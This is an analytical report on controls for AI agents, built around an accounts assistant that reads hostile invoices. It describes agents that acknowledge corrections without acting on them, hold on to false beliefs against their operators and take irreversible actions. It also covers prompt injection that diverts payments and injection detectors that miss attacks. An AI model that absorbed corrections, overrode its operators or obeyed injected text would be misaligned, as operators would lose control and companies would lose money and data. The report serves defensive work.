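A company can estimate what its controls achieve together by following hostile documents through them:

`expected loss = N × p × (1 − g) × (1 − d × c) × L`

Suppose the accounts assistant reads 1,000 hostile invoices in a year (`N`). The other figures here are also illustrative:

1. The model obeys a share `p` of the invoices. If `p` is 0.02, it makes 20 harmful requests.
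2. The gate blocks a share `g` of those requests. If `g` is 0.8, it blocks 16 and the other four execute.
3. Staff detect a share `d` of the executed actions in time. If `d` is 0.75, they detect three of the four.
4. They correct a share `c` of the actions they detect. If `c` is 0.9, they correct 2.7 of the three on average.
5. This leaves 4 − 2.7 = 1.3 losses. If each costs £20,000 (`L`), the expected loss is £26,000.

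Changing one figure at a time shows what the result depends on:

| Change | Losses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | £26,000 |
| The model obeys half the invoices (`p` = 0.5) | 32.5 | £650,000 |
| Nobody can correct the harm (`c` = 0) | 4 | £80,000 |
| Staff detect only a quarter of executed actions (`d` = 0.25) | 3.1 | £62,000 |

`p` could rise sharply because attackers adapt their wording to the model they face. The £650,000 estimate may even be too low, since it assumes that the gate and the clerk handle 500 harmful requests as well as they handled 20.

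For disclosed data, such as a supplier list emailed to a stranger, `c` is zero, so the value of `d` does not affect the result.

The 1.3 losses are an average over many possible years. If the cases are independent, the company has about a 27% chance of no losses in a given year, so one year without losses is weak evidence that the controls work.

The formula also leaves out the cost of the controls and of false alarms. It treats `N` as fixed, although attackers will probably send more invoices if the early ones succeed. And a single value of `L` can't describe both a diverted payment and a leaked supplier list, so the company should calculate the two separately.

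### When two controls miss the same attacks

The formula remains correct when failures overlap, provided each rate describes the cases that reach the control. For example, `d` is the detection rate among the four actions that the gate let through. The company will get the wrong answer if it instead uses its detector's score on attacks in general.

Suppose the detector catches 15 of the 20 harmful requests in a test, or 75%. This score is compatible with very different results on the four requests that matter:

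| | Caught among the 16 the gate blocks | Caught among the 4 the gate misses | Remaining losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are unrelated | 12 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Failures overlap | 14 | 1 | 3.1 |

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an analysis of AI systems that write, protect and test software, gives a formula for the overlap. Applied to the gate and the detector, it becomes:

`P(both miss) = P(gate misses) × P(detector misses) + covariance`

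In the overlapping case, both controls miss the same three of the 20 requests, a joint miss rate of 0.15. If their misses were independent, the expected rate would be 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the covariance is 0.10. Ghanem also proposes dividing the observed rate by the expected rate. Here the ratio is 3, so the two controls fail together three times as often as independent controls with the same miss rates would.

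Controls built by different people can still fail on the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. In 1986, Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written separately to the same specification. According to Ghanem, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of fault.

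Anthropic's published test of approval prompts for AI agents shows some overlap between people's failures and an AI classifier's. People refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If their failures were unrelated to the classifier's, they should have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, but they refused six. Perhaps the commands that looked acceptable to the classifier also looked acceptable to people.

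A weak check can therefore prevent more losses than a strong one that overlaps with the gate. A detector that catches only half of harmful requests, including half of those the gate misses, would leave 4 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = 2.2 losses, compared with 3.1 for the overlapping detector that scored 75%.

### What controls can share

The most obvious shared weakness is using one model both to act and to check. If the model that processes an invoice also reviews the resulting change to bank details, wording that misled it the first time may mislead it again. Ghanem lists other things two AI systems can share, including training data, a parent model, safety training and the surrounding software. Buying the second model from another company removes only some of these.

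Two models can also fail together if they both read the attacker's text. Anthropic's auto mode avoids this, because the classifier that reviews actions never sees the content that the injection detector scans. An attack must get past the detector and then make the agent attempt an action that the classifier allows. The separation isn't perfect, because the classifier reads the agent's tool calls, which the attacker's text can influence. Delegation can weaken it further, because the second agent's classifier treats the first agent's message as a user's request, much as in boundary laundering. Anthropic therefore also checks each task when one agent assigns it to another.

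*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured what happens when hostile text addresses the checker directly. Adding such text raised the share of attacks missed by a general-purpose model acting as judge from 71% to 81%. But it lowered the miss rates of two specialised detectors, from 56% to 4% for one and from 68% to 19% for the other. An attacker who tries to persuade the judge may therefore trigger a specialised detector, which is a good reason to use both.

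Controls can fail together if they share a credential or setting. If the assistant's credential also lets it change the gate's rules, delete log entries and overwrite backups, anyone who steals that credential can defeat prevention, detection and correction. A shared list of trusted addresses creates a similar risk. In the Salesforce case, researchers bought a lapsed domain that the company still trusted. According to O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, the traffic looked legitimate to every security control.

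In a small finance department, the shared weakness may be a person. Suppose one clerk approves bank changes, reads the log in the evening and calls the bank when something goes wrong. `g`, `d` and `c` all depend on that clerk's attention, and approval fatigue can lower all three. A second clerk helps only if the two judge independently. Ghanem points out that people who see a machine's verdict before forming a judgement are no longer independent of the machine. A clerk should therefore phone the supplier before looking at the detector's score.

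### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Recent evidence suggests that using another developer's model to check the first one's work, as many companies would do in response to this problem, helps less than they might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. One of its datasets contains the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. This is a problem for buyers, who would naturally choose the two most accurate models available.

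Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Correlations between human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, `φ`, into a number of effectively independent votes:

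`effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)`

With nine models (`k` = 9) and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was also at most 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best single member.

None of these three studies tested prompt injection, and newer models have replaced many of the ones they used. People disagree on many of Kohli's items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

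Biswas tested three injection detectors from two vendors on hidden instructions that changed a model's behaviour without containing obviously harmful content. The detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of these instructions. When Biswas tried the missed attacks on two small models, they succeeded about as often as the attacks the detectors caught.

Using several models can still be worth the money. Ghanem cites an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI coding agents write 48 versions of the program from Knight and Leveson's study. The versions shared many faults, but a majority vote among three of them cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. A company that adds a second model should expect this kind of improvement, which is much smaller than multiplying the failure rates would predict.

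Checks of a different kind are more independent. Ghanem observes that a conventional program with fixed rules doesn't share a language model's blind spots, but that its weakness is that the rules may not cover every case. A person therefore still has to decide whether the gate's rules cover every action that could divert a payment.

Checks can also differ in the evidence they use. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) found that detection from an email's text alone was brittle, while the later stages of an attack were easier to recognise once the agent had made a tool call. In a sample of the detector's errors, 44% were missed attacks, many of which resembled ordinary meeting confirmations. A second text detector might well miss those too. But if the attack makes the agent write to an unknown address, a check on the tool call can catch it even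 when the text looks normal.

### What research has covered

A company that wants to fill in the formula will find much more research on some terms than on others. Chen and colleagues, in the survey *Clawed and Dangerous*, ran 14 search queries across leading conferences and several databases of papers. They covered January 2023 to March 2026, with a few older papers for background. After removing duplicates and screening the results, they kept 50 papers, 45 on agent security and five on related engineering methods. They then recorded which phases of an agent's life each paper addressed:

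| Phase | Papers |
|---|---|
| Operations | 20 |
| Testing | 19 |
| Execution | 19 |
| Design | 16 |
| Deployment | 7 |
| Implementation | 5 |
| Input | 3 |
| Memory | 3 |

The counts add up to more than 50 because a paper can cover several phases. The count for operations, which includes logging, incident response and recovery, is misleadingly high because most of those 20 papers mention the subject only in passing.

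The survey also counted how many papers studied each trust boundary, a point where data or authority passes between parties that don't fully trust each other. Seventeen papers covered the boundary between outside content and the agent, and eight covered the boundary between the agent and its tools. Only three covered the boundary between an organisation and the people operating its agents, and two covered the supply chain through which companies obtain tools.

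Defences are similarly uneven. Chen and colleagues compared 12 systems and found that 11 control the agent's use of tools, only two partly address recovery, and none protects the integrity of the agent's memory. There is plenty of research to help estimate `p` and `g` in the formula, less for `d` and very little for `c`.

These counts are approximate because one person classified all the papers, and 37 of the 50 were preprints. The survey also covers research on agents, not what companies do. Banks recalled payments and administrators restored databases long before agents existed, so a company can borrow their recovery methods. But there isn't yet much evidence of how well those methods work after an agent has been attacked.

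### Prevention first or recovery first?

One argument for spending first on prevention is that some harms can't be undone. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, says that recovery tools restore "files, not privacy".

The formula also gives prevention an advantage in the example. Raising `g` from 0.8 to 0.9 would halve the expected loss to £13,000. Raising `d` by the same ten points would reduce it only to £18,800, and perfect correction would still leave £20,000, because staff can't correct what they haven't detected. The comparison is a little unfair, because raising `g` to 0.9 means stopping half the attacks that now get through, which may be much harder than reading the log more often.

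The opposing view is that a company should assume an attacker will get in, and build its means of recovery first. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, offer some mathematical support. They consider a defender who repeatedly tests a system and fixes whatever the tests find. If there are `M` possible attacks and each unfixed one has at least a probability `e` of discovery per round, the chance that any remain after `t` rounds is at most:

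`M × (1 − e)^t`

With 1,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each per round, the defender needs almost 1,000 rounds to be 95% sure of having fixed them all. This assumes that every fix works and no later update undoes it. If new attacks keep becoming possible, the defender may eventually fix each one but always have some left to fix. The finance department's situation is closer to this second case, because fraudsters can word an invoice in endless ways.

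Recovery also helps when no attacker is involved, such as when the assistant makes a mistake. In joint guidance quoted by the security company Sysdig, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This ranks recovery above efficiency, but not above prevention. Chen and colleagues also want recovery to be a primary concern in an agent's design, alongside strict limits on its authority.

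Economic models don't settle the order either. *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) models a defender who divides a fixed budget between protecting computers and cleaning up compromised ones. The better the defender's detectors are, the more of the budget should go to prevention, because accurate detectors show where to clean up and a smaller clean-up budget is then enough. The model measures harm by how long a computer stays compromised, which suits infected machines better than a payment that is gone in a day.

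Majumdar and Chavan also model a defender who chooses how much to spend on finding weaknesses and how much on repairing compromises, knowing that the attacker will respond. Depending on the costs, the defender may do best to fund both, only one or neither. In their simulations, faster repair could shorten compromises without making them less frequent.

Experts seem to value both preventive and corrective controls. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society. Permission frameworks for agents ranked third for importance. Plans for responding to AI security incidents ranked third for cost-effectiveness but weren't in the top ten for importance. Some authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services.

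Part of the disagreement comes from treating what to build first and what to spend most on as the same decision. Several recovery measures are cheap but work only if they are in place before the attack. The finance department should have version history for supplier records, a log that the assistant can't edit and a contact at the bank before the assistant reads its first real invoice. After that, most of the money should go to preventing actions that nobody can reverse, such as emailing the supplier list. A clerk can easily correct a change to bank details until the next payment leaves, so a daily comparison of the supplier file may achieve more there than a second injection filter that misses the same invoices as the first.

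## A military framework built on the three types

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes the Agentic Military AI Governance Framework, a complete scheme built on the three types of control for AI agents that armed forces might use. Its reference event is people losing control of an agent. Preventive controls make that less likely, detective controls measure how much control people still have, and corrective controls restore it or bring the mission to a safe halt.

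Sahoo mainly argues that human control of military AI can weaken during a mission, though debates treat it as something a system either has or lacks. A commander therefore needs to know how strong that control currently is and whether it is enough for the task.

### Six ways to lose control

The framework covers six failures, which Sahoo expects in civilian agents too. The examples here transfer them to accounts payable:

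| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent takes an instruction to mean something its operator didn't intend | Told to "clear the backlog", the assistant pays disputed invoices |
| Correction absorption | The agent acknowledges a correction but hardly changes what it does | Told to hold a supplier's payments, it moves them to tomorrow |
| Belief resistance | The agent's own evidence outweighs the operator's word | It keeps using a false account number because three emails support it |
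| Commitment irreversibility | Small, permitted actions add up to something nobody can undo | It makes many payments, each just under the approval limit |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | The clerk doesn't know that it changed an account this morning |
| Cascade severance | Agents react defensively to each other's odd behaviour until people can't direct the group | Two agents treat each other's messages, and then the clerk's, as hostile |

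Untrusted input can cause several of these. Sahoo mentions planted intelligence, false sensor readings and indirect prompt injection as ways to change how an agent interprets a genuine order. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used signs placed in view of the camera to mislead a real robotic vehicle and a simulated drone making an emergency landing. *RIPA* (2026) reports that robots run by language models accepted distance readings that didn't match their surroundings.

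Sahoo assigns developers to build each control, procurement agencies to verify it before buying, commanders to operate it, national regulators to audit it and international bodies to set norms. This meets the requirement for a named owner better than many civilian proposals do.

### The preventive control: an irreversibility budget

An irreversibility budget limits how much an agent can do that nobody can undo. Each possible action `a` gets a score `ι(a)` between 0 and 1, which turns the degrees of reversibility into numbers. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The software adds up the scores of all the tool calls so far:

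`I_C(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)`

When the total reaches the budget `I_B`, which the commander sets for the mission, the agent must pause and ask for new authorisation. It must also show its planned tool calls and how much they are projected to add to the total, so the commander can step in earlier. A group of agents also has a collective budget.

Suppose the finance department scores a lookup at 0, a payment at 0.2 and an email to an outsider at 1, and sets a budget of 3. Ten payments and one email would use it up.

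The best evidence for such budgets is a simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026). Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company tolerated a total exposure of $250,000 a day. A price alert then prompted them all to try to buy at once. With only individual limits, every order was permitted, and exposure averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times. A shared budget kept exposure within the company's limit in all 300 simulated runs.

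Mohammadi measures the budget in money and charges each order 52% of its value. That percentage is an estimate of the loss after recovery, and it should be too low in only one case in twenty. A $50,000 order therefore uses $26,000 of the daily budget, which has room for nine such orders.

The budget depends on these charges being accurate. The simulated company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs when it charged half the correct amount, and in 77% when colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable. Simply adding up the charges also fails if one cause makes many losses harder to recover at the same time. Mohammadi considers a plain cumulative cap like Sahoo's suitable for agents that act rarely and under human supervision, but not for large fleets.

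### The detective control: the Control Quality Score

The Control Quality Score combines six measures, one per failure. Each runs from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control), and the score is the lowest of them:

`CQS(t) = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)`

| Measure | Calculation | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| `n₁` Interpretation | 1 minus the average gap between intended and actual meaning | 0.7 |
| `n₂` Correction | Actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change, divided by a target and capped at 1 | 0.6 |
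| `n₃` Agreement | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's and operator's confidence, as a share of the maximum gap | 0.6 |
| `n₄` Budget left | 1 − `I_C` ÷ `I_B` | 0.3 |
| `n₅` Freshness | 1 minus the time since the last confirmed briefing, as a share of the maximum time | 0.5 |
| `n₆` Group coherence | Share of agents that respond correctly and follow their orders | 0.7 |

For example, if a drone is 62% confident that a truck carries weapons and its operator is 20% confident, the gap is 0.42. With a maximum gap of 1, `n₃` is 0.58.

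The operator keeps some of these figures current by sending the agent harmless test corrections, called probes, that look like routine commands, such as turning a secondary sensor slightly. An agent that begins to ignore small corrections may later ignore important ones.

### The corrective controls: restrictions and belief resets

The score determines how much the agent may do. The last column suggests a civilian equivalent:

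| Score | Level | Military agent | Accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continues its mission | Works as usual |
| 0.6–0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Continues, with more briefings and probes | Works as usual while a clerk reads the log every hour |
| 0.4–0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Takes only reversible actions; the budget is frozen | Looks things up and drafts replies |
| 0.2–0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Protects itself and holds position; a person authorises each action | Needs approval for every tool call |
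| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Returns to base, holds position or powers down | Stops, with scheduled payments on hold |

Sahoo wants software outside the agent to enforce these limits, for the same reason that a policy gate sits outside the model. However, the paper describes removing tools only for scores below 0.4. An agent that has just ignored a correction may well score between 0.4 and 0.6, where telling it to take only reversible actions would not be enough.

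If an agent holds on to a false belief, the operator can order a belief reset. In a partial reset, the operator selects the disputed assessments. The software returns the agent's confidence in them to a neutral starting point, and the agent rebuilds them from approved sources. A full reset returns all the agent's beliefs to a verified baseline. An audit then traces which sources caused the problem, and the other agents receive a warning about them.

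Sahoo doesn't explain how to set a language model's confidence to neutral. The obvious method is to tell the model to disregard a source, but this can make it abandon a conclusion that other evidence still supports. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) had ten open-weight models choose a candidate and then withdrew one reason for the choice. When the remaining evidence called for a different candidate, the models were right 93.1% of the time. When it still supported the original one, they were right only 46.7% of the time, which rose to 74.5% when they wrote a short explanation before answering. A drone told that one sensor feed is false might similarly drop a true sighting that its own camera supports.

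Editing stored memories is more promising. Wang and colleagues tested memory repair and found that clearing the whole memory, which resembles a full reset, led to a correct answer in only 40.7% of cases and deleted every harmless memory. Their targeted repair did much better on both measures, although the failure often returned. Rerunning about three-quarters of the agent's earlier steps cut the recurrence rate from 26.6% to 7.1% but required about four times as many model calls.

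Sahoo's source audit also has some support from *memorywire* (2026), which compared seven ways to clean a poisoned memory. It scored each from 0 to 1 on how well it removed false entries, kept useful ones and prevented a relapse. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036 because the false entries read like ordinary facts.

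### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the framework with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a contested river crossing. Each drone has an irreversibility budget of 5.0, and the group has a collective budget of 25.0. The operator receives a briefing every 15 minutes.

At minute 23, an adversary feeds in false sensor data suggesting a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones accept it with high confidence. The operator has not endorsed their assessment, so the agreement measure falls and the framework moves to elevated monitoring. The commander asks for more frequent briefings and probes the three drones.

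At minute 28, the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third, which has gathered more evidence from the false source, acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. Its repositioning and transmissions also use more of the budget. The score falls below 0.6, which limits every drone to reversible actions.

At minute 33, the commander orders a partial belief reset for the disobedient drone, and an audit flags the false feed for the whole group. By minute 45, after a scheduled briefing, the mission is back to normal.

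| Measure | Minute 0 | 23 | 28 | 33 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | Not given |
| Correction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 | Not given |
| Agreement | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 | Not given |
| Budget left | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Not given |
| Freshness | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Not given |
| Group coherence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Not given |
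| **Score** | **0.92** | **0.64** | **0.58** | **0.71** | **0.86** |

### Problems with the arithmetic

The final score of 0.86 doesn't follow from the rules. At minute 33 the drones have 0.71 of the budget left, so they have used 0.29 × 5.0 = 1.45. Irreversibility only accumulates, so without a new budget the score at minute 45 can't exceed 0.71. A score of 0.86 after using 1.45 would require a budget of about 10.4, more than twice the original. Commanders can replenish a budget under the rules in Sahoo's appendix, but no replenishment appears in the scenario. Without a replenishment, the mission would have stayed under elevated monitoring.

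The correction measure of 0.67 at minute 28 is also inconsistent with the others. The drone made 40% of the intended change, and dividing 0.4 by the target gives 0.67 only if the target is 0.6, the minimum that Sahoo sets for moderate corrections. But the table leaves the ratios of 0.92 at the start and 0.88 after the reset unchanged, which implies a target of 1. With that target throughout, both the measure at minute 28 and the score are 0.40. The caption to one of Sahoo's charts describes this measure as below its alert threshold of 0.6, which fits 0.40 but not 0.67.

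| | Minute 0 | 23 | 28 | 33 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Score with a target of 1 and no new budget | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.71 at most |

A score of 0.40 is just inside the restricted band. If the drone had moved 39% of its sensor time instead of 40%, all eight drones would have had to hold position. A commander would want to know which target applies before relying on the result.

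Group coherence should probably have dropped too, from 1.0 to about 0.88 (7/8), because one drone in eight was not following its orders. The lower value wouldn't change any of the scores.

The score also creates a design problem, because it limits a drone to reversible actions long before the drone has used its budget. The limit applies once the drone has used more than 40%, which puts the budget measure below 0.6. A commander who sets a budget of 5.0 is therefore in effect setting one of about 2.0. No action uses more than 1, so the drone can never use more than 3.0 and won't reach the alert at 30% remaining or the pause at 5.0.

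These errors are fixable, and they don't refute the idea of measuring control. But Sahoo uses the scenario to show that the framework is coherent, and nobody has yet run it on real or simulated drones. Sahoo chose the numbers behind the claim that the corrective controls restored normal operations within 22 minutes. Sahoo also acknowledges that the measures need calibration and that the workload may be too much for operators.

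### What the score depends on

The agreement measure works only if operators assess the situation independently. If the operator at the river crossing had had as much confidence in the false sensor data as the drones reported, the confidence gap would have been close to zero, and the lowest remaining measure at minute 23 would have been 0.85. The framework would have reported normal operations while the attack succeeded. The measure fails in the same way if a busy operator copies the drone's confidence into the form.

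How likely this is depends partly on training. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy to identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust than comparable members of the public, which is mildly encouraging, but a 12-minute survey is very different from a real mission. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate, so accurate drones may make the agreement measure less reliable.

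The measure also counts disagreement as a loss of control, whoever is right. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Under Sahoo's rules, a similar disagreement would lower the score, and the operator could order a reset of the agent's correct belief. Agents must show the operator conflicting evidence, which might help, but if the operator insists, they must defer unless a built-in safety limit forbids it.

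Other measures lack a method of measurement. Sahoo defines the interpretation measure through tests before deployment, in which a panel writes down what each instruction means. In the scenario, however, the measure is updated every few minutes, and Sahoo doesn't explain how. The correction measure requires someone to quantify the change that an order should produce, which is easy for sensor time but hard for an order like "be more careful near the bridge".

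The closest thing to a published test of corrections is *When Users Change Their Mind*, in which Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web agents 60% of the way through a task to correct a mistake in the request. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models but now an old one, completed just over half of the corrected tasks within about 15 more actions. Some of the failures probably happened because the agents weren't capable of the task, so this isn't a correction ratio, but it suggests that corrections can fail even when no false belief leads the agent to resist them.

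Taking the minimum is cautious because five good measures can't offset a bad one, but the resulting score doesn't show how many are bad. An agent with one measure at 0.58 and the rest higher gets the same score, and the same restrictions, as an agent with all six at 0.58. Sahoo writes that the score at minute 28 reflected the combined effect of two falling measures, but on the published figures it would have been 0.58 even if the correction measure had stayed at 0.90. The commander can see all six measures on a dashboard, but the automatic response uses only the lowest. A simple improvement would be to move down one more level when two or more measures are below their alert thresholds.

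A minimum also gives attackers an easy target, because lowering any one measure is enough to restrict the agents. Sahoo calls this denial of governance. For example, an adversary might fake signs that a good sensor is compromised so that the operator resets accurate beliefs. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random, which would make the attack harder to aim but wouldn't stop it.

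### What the accounts assistant could use

The Control Quality Score itself would do little for the finance department. When the assistant changed supplier 1182's account on Monday at 09:14, no clerk had corrected it, so there was no correction to measure. No clerk had stated a view on the account number either, and the change was still reversible, so the score would probably have stayed in the normal range. The score measures whether an agent obeys its operator, but a confused deputy can obey the clerk and still follow instructions in an invoice.

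The levels of restriction would also work well for the assistant, with simpler triggers. If an injection detector flags an invoice, or a supplier denies having changed banks, the policy gate could limit the assistant to lookups and drafts until a clerk has investigated. The gate should at first restrict only the affected supplier or session. Otherwise, a fraudster could cause denial of governance by sending a few obviously hostile emails to stop the whole department's payments.

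An irreversibility budget would also be useful, preferably measured in money. The department could count only first payments to new or changed accounts, and cap their daily total across all its agents. Counting every payment would use up the budget on legitimate work, since paying suppliers is the assistant's job. The department should be careful about refilling the budget, because in one of Mohammadi's simulations, an attacker who spread a campaign over three budget periods still got 72% of it through.

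A budget can't replace a ban, however. With the illustrative budget of 3, emailing the supplier list to a stranger uses 1, so the assistant could do it and still have two-thirds of its budget left. The gate should block that email regardless of how much budget is left.

The finance department mainly needs the part of the belief reset that relies on provenance. A clerk who discovers a fraudulent invoice could have the software remove every memory that came from the invoice's sender, then start a new session. The clerk shouldn't just tell the assistant to forget the invoice, because the models in the study by Park and colleagues often discarded sound conclusions along with the withdrawn evidence.

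## What official guidance requires and how controls are tested

Most official guidance for civilian agents is voluntary, and much of it builds on security practices that companies already have. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, all from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks instead of treating AI security as a separate discipline. A company that already sorts its controls by type can therefore sort its controls for agents the same way.

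### Five categories of risk

The agencies sort risks by cause. The last column applies their categories to the accounts assistant:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity | The assistant can edit supplier records that it only needs to read |
| Design and configuration | Someone sets the system up insecurely | A currency converter gets the assistant's full access |
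| Behaviour | The agent acts in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | The assistant obeys an instruction in an invoice |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents, tools and data | A purchasing agent's mistake about a supplier leads to a wrong payment |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action or who is responsible | Three agents handled a payment, and their logs don't match |

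The fraudulent invoice can fall into several of these categories at once. The assistant follows its instructions (behaviour), has a permission it didn't need (privilege) and leaves a log that doesn't show which document prompted the change (accountability). A company that files the incident under one category may fix only that weakness.

### Developers, vendors and operators

The agencies group about a hundred recommendations into four stages, and name the readers for whom each stage is most relevant:

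| Stage | Main readers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity; build in points where a person can interrupt it |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Test agents with hostile inputs; keep a register of third-party components |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Model likely threats; widen an agent's access in phases |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitor the agent; approve high-impact actions; limit its privileges |

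This table divides up the advice, not legal liability, and one company can have several roles. The finance department's company is both developer and operator if it builds the assistant with Anthropic's toolkit. If it buys the assistant, it depends on design decisions it may know nothing about.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that nobody in such a supply chain has complete information. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and customers don't know the weaknesses. Contracts can provide some of the missing information. The UK's financial regulator already requires firms that outsource IT to secure certain terms, including disclosure of important developments and access for auditors. The finance department could ask its vendor for advance notice of new tools, exportable logs and permission for an auditor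 to run tests.

### The recommendations by control type

The table below classifies thirteen of the agencies' recommendations as preventive, detective or corrective, since the agencies don't label them this way. The classification uses the four events from the accounts example: hostile text enters the context (E1), the model requests the change (E2), the records system carries it out (E3) and money leaves (E4).

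| Recommendation | Type | Reference event |
|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs for injected instructions | Preventive | E1 |
| Give the model a clear hierarchy of instructions | Preventive | E2 |
| Restrict agents to approved tools and versions | Preventive | E3 |
| Check identity and permission centrally at every request | Preventive | E3 |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Preventive | E3 |
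| Run agents where they can't write to logs | Preventive | An agent alters the evidence |
| Record which tools an agent used and what it retrieved | Detective | E2 and E3 |
| Alert staff when an agent departs from its normal behaviour | Detective | E2 and E3 |
| Compare agents' reports with system logs | Detective | E3 |
| Cut an agent's permissions automatically after unexpected behaviour | Corrective | E2 |
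| Return the agent to a version known to be good | Corrective | E1, if hostile text changed its memory or settings |
| Make completed tasks reversible | Corrective | E3 |
| Prepare and test a response to a compromised agent | Corrective | E3 and E4 |

The corrective recommendations are the least specific. The agencies recommend rollback and tested response procedures, but they give no advice on recalling a payment or warning people whose data has leaked.

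Some of the other advice depends on more independence between AI systems than a company is likely to get. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that several agents and a person approve those with high stakes. Kohli's results suggest that a panel of similar agents may do little better than its best member alone. For bank details, a fixed rule in the policy gate is a better second check.

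The agencies also set no performance targets, such as the share of attacks a filter must stop or how quickly staff must be able to halt an agent. A company has to set its own targets before anyone can test its controls against them.

### The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks

The agencies' most restrictive advice is to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken strictly, this rules out the accounts assistant, which handles bank details and payments.

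Many organisations are not following the Five Eyes guidance. The agencies behind it observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, wrote a framework for its examiners that covers the use of AI, including agents, in payments, credit decisions and fraud detection. Two other US agencies co-wrote the Five Eyes guidance, so an American bank can get noticeably different impressions from different parts of its own government.

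The guidance also contains rules for approving high-stakes actions, which companies wouldn't need if they used agents only for low-risk tasks. The agencies therefore probably mean that companies should start with low-risk work. They recommend widening an agent's access in phases and reducing it again after failures.

To decide what is low-risk, the OCC suggests considering the possible consequences, how much power to act the bank has given the technology and how closely people supervise it, rather than how advanced it is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By this measure, the accounts assistant is low-risk when it looks up purchase orders but high-risk when it changes bank details. The finance department could follow the Five Eyes advice much more closely by removing the assistant's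 permission to make those changes.

The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent. If suppliers entered new bank details on a secure website and staff verified them by phone, the assistant would not need to take account numbers from emails.

### NIST's planned overlays

NIST may eventually give American companies more precise instructions through an overlay to Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay selects the controls relevant to one kind of system and explains how to apply them there. For example, the catalogue includes least privilege, and an overlay for agents might specify that each agent needs its own account and that its permissions expire when the task ends.

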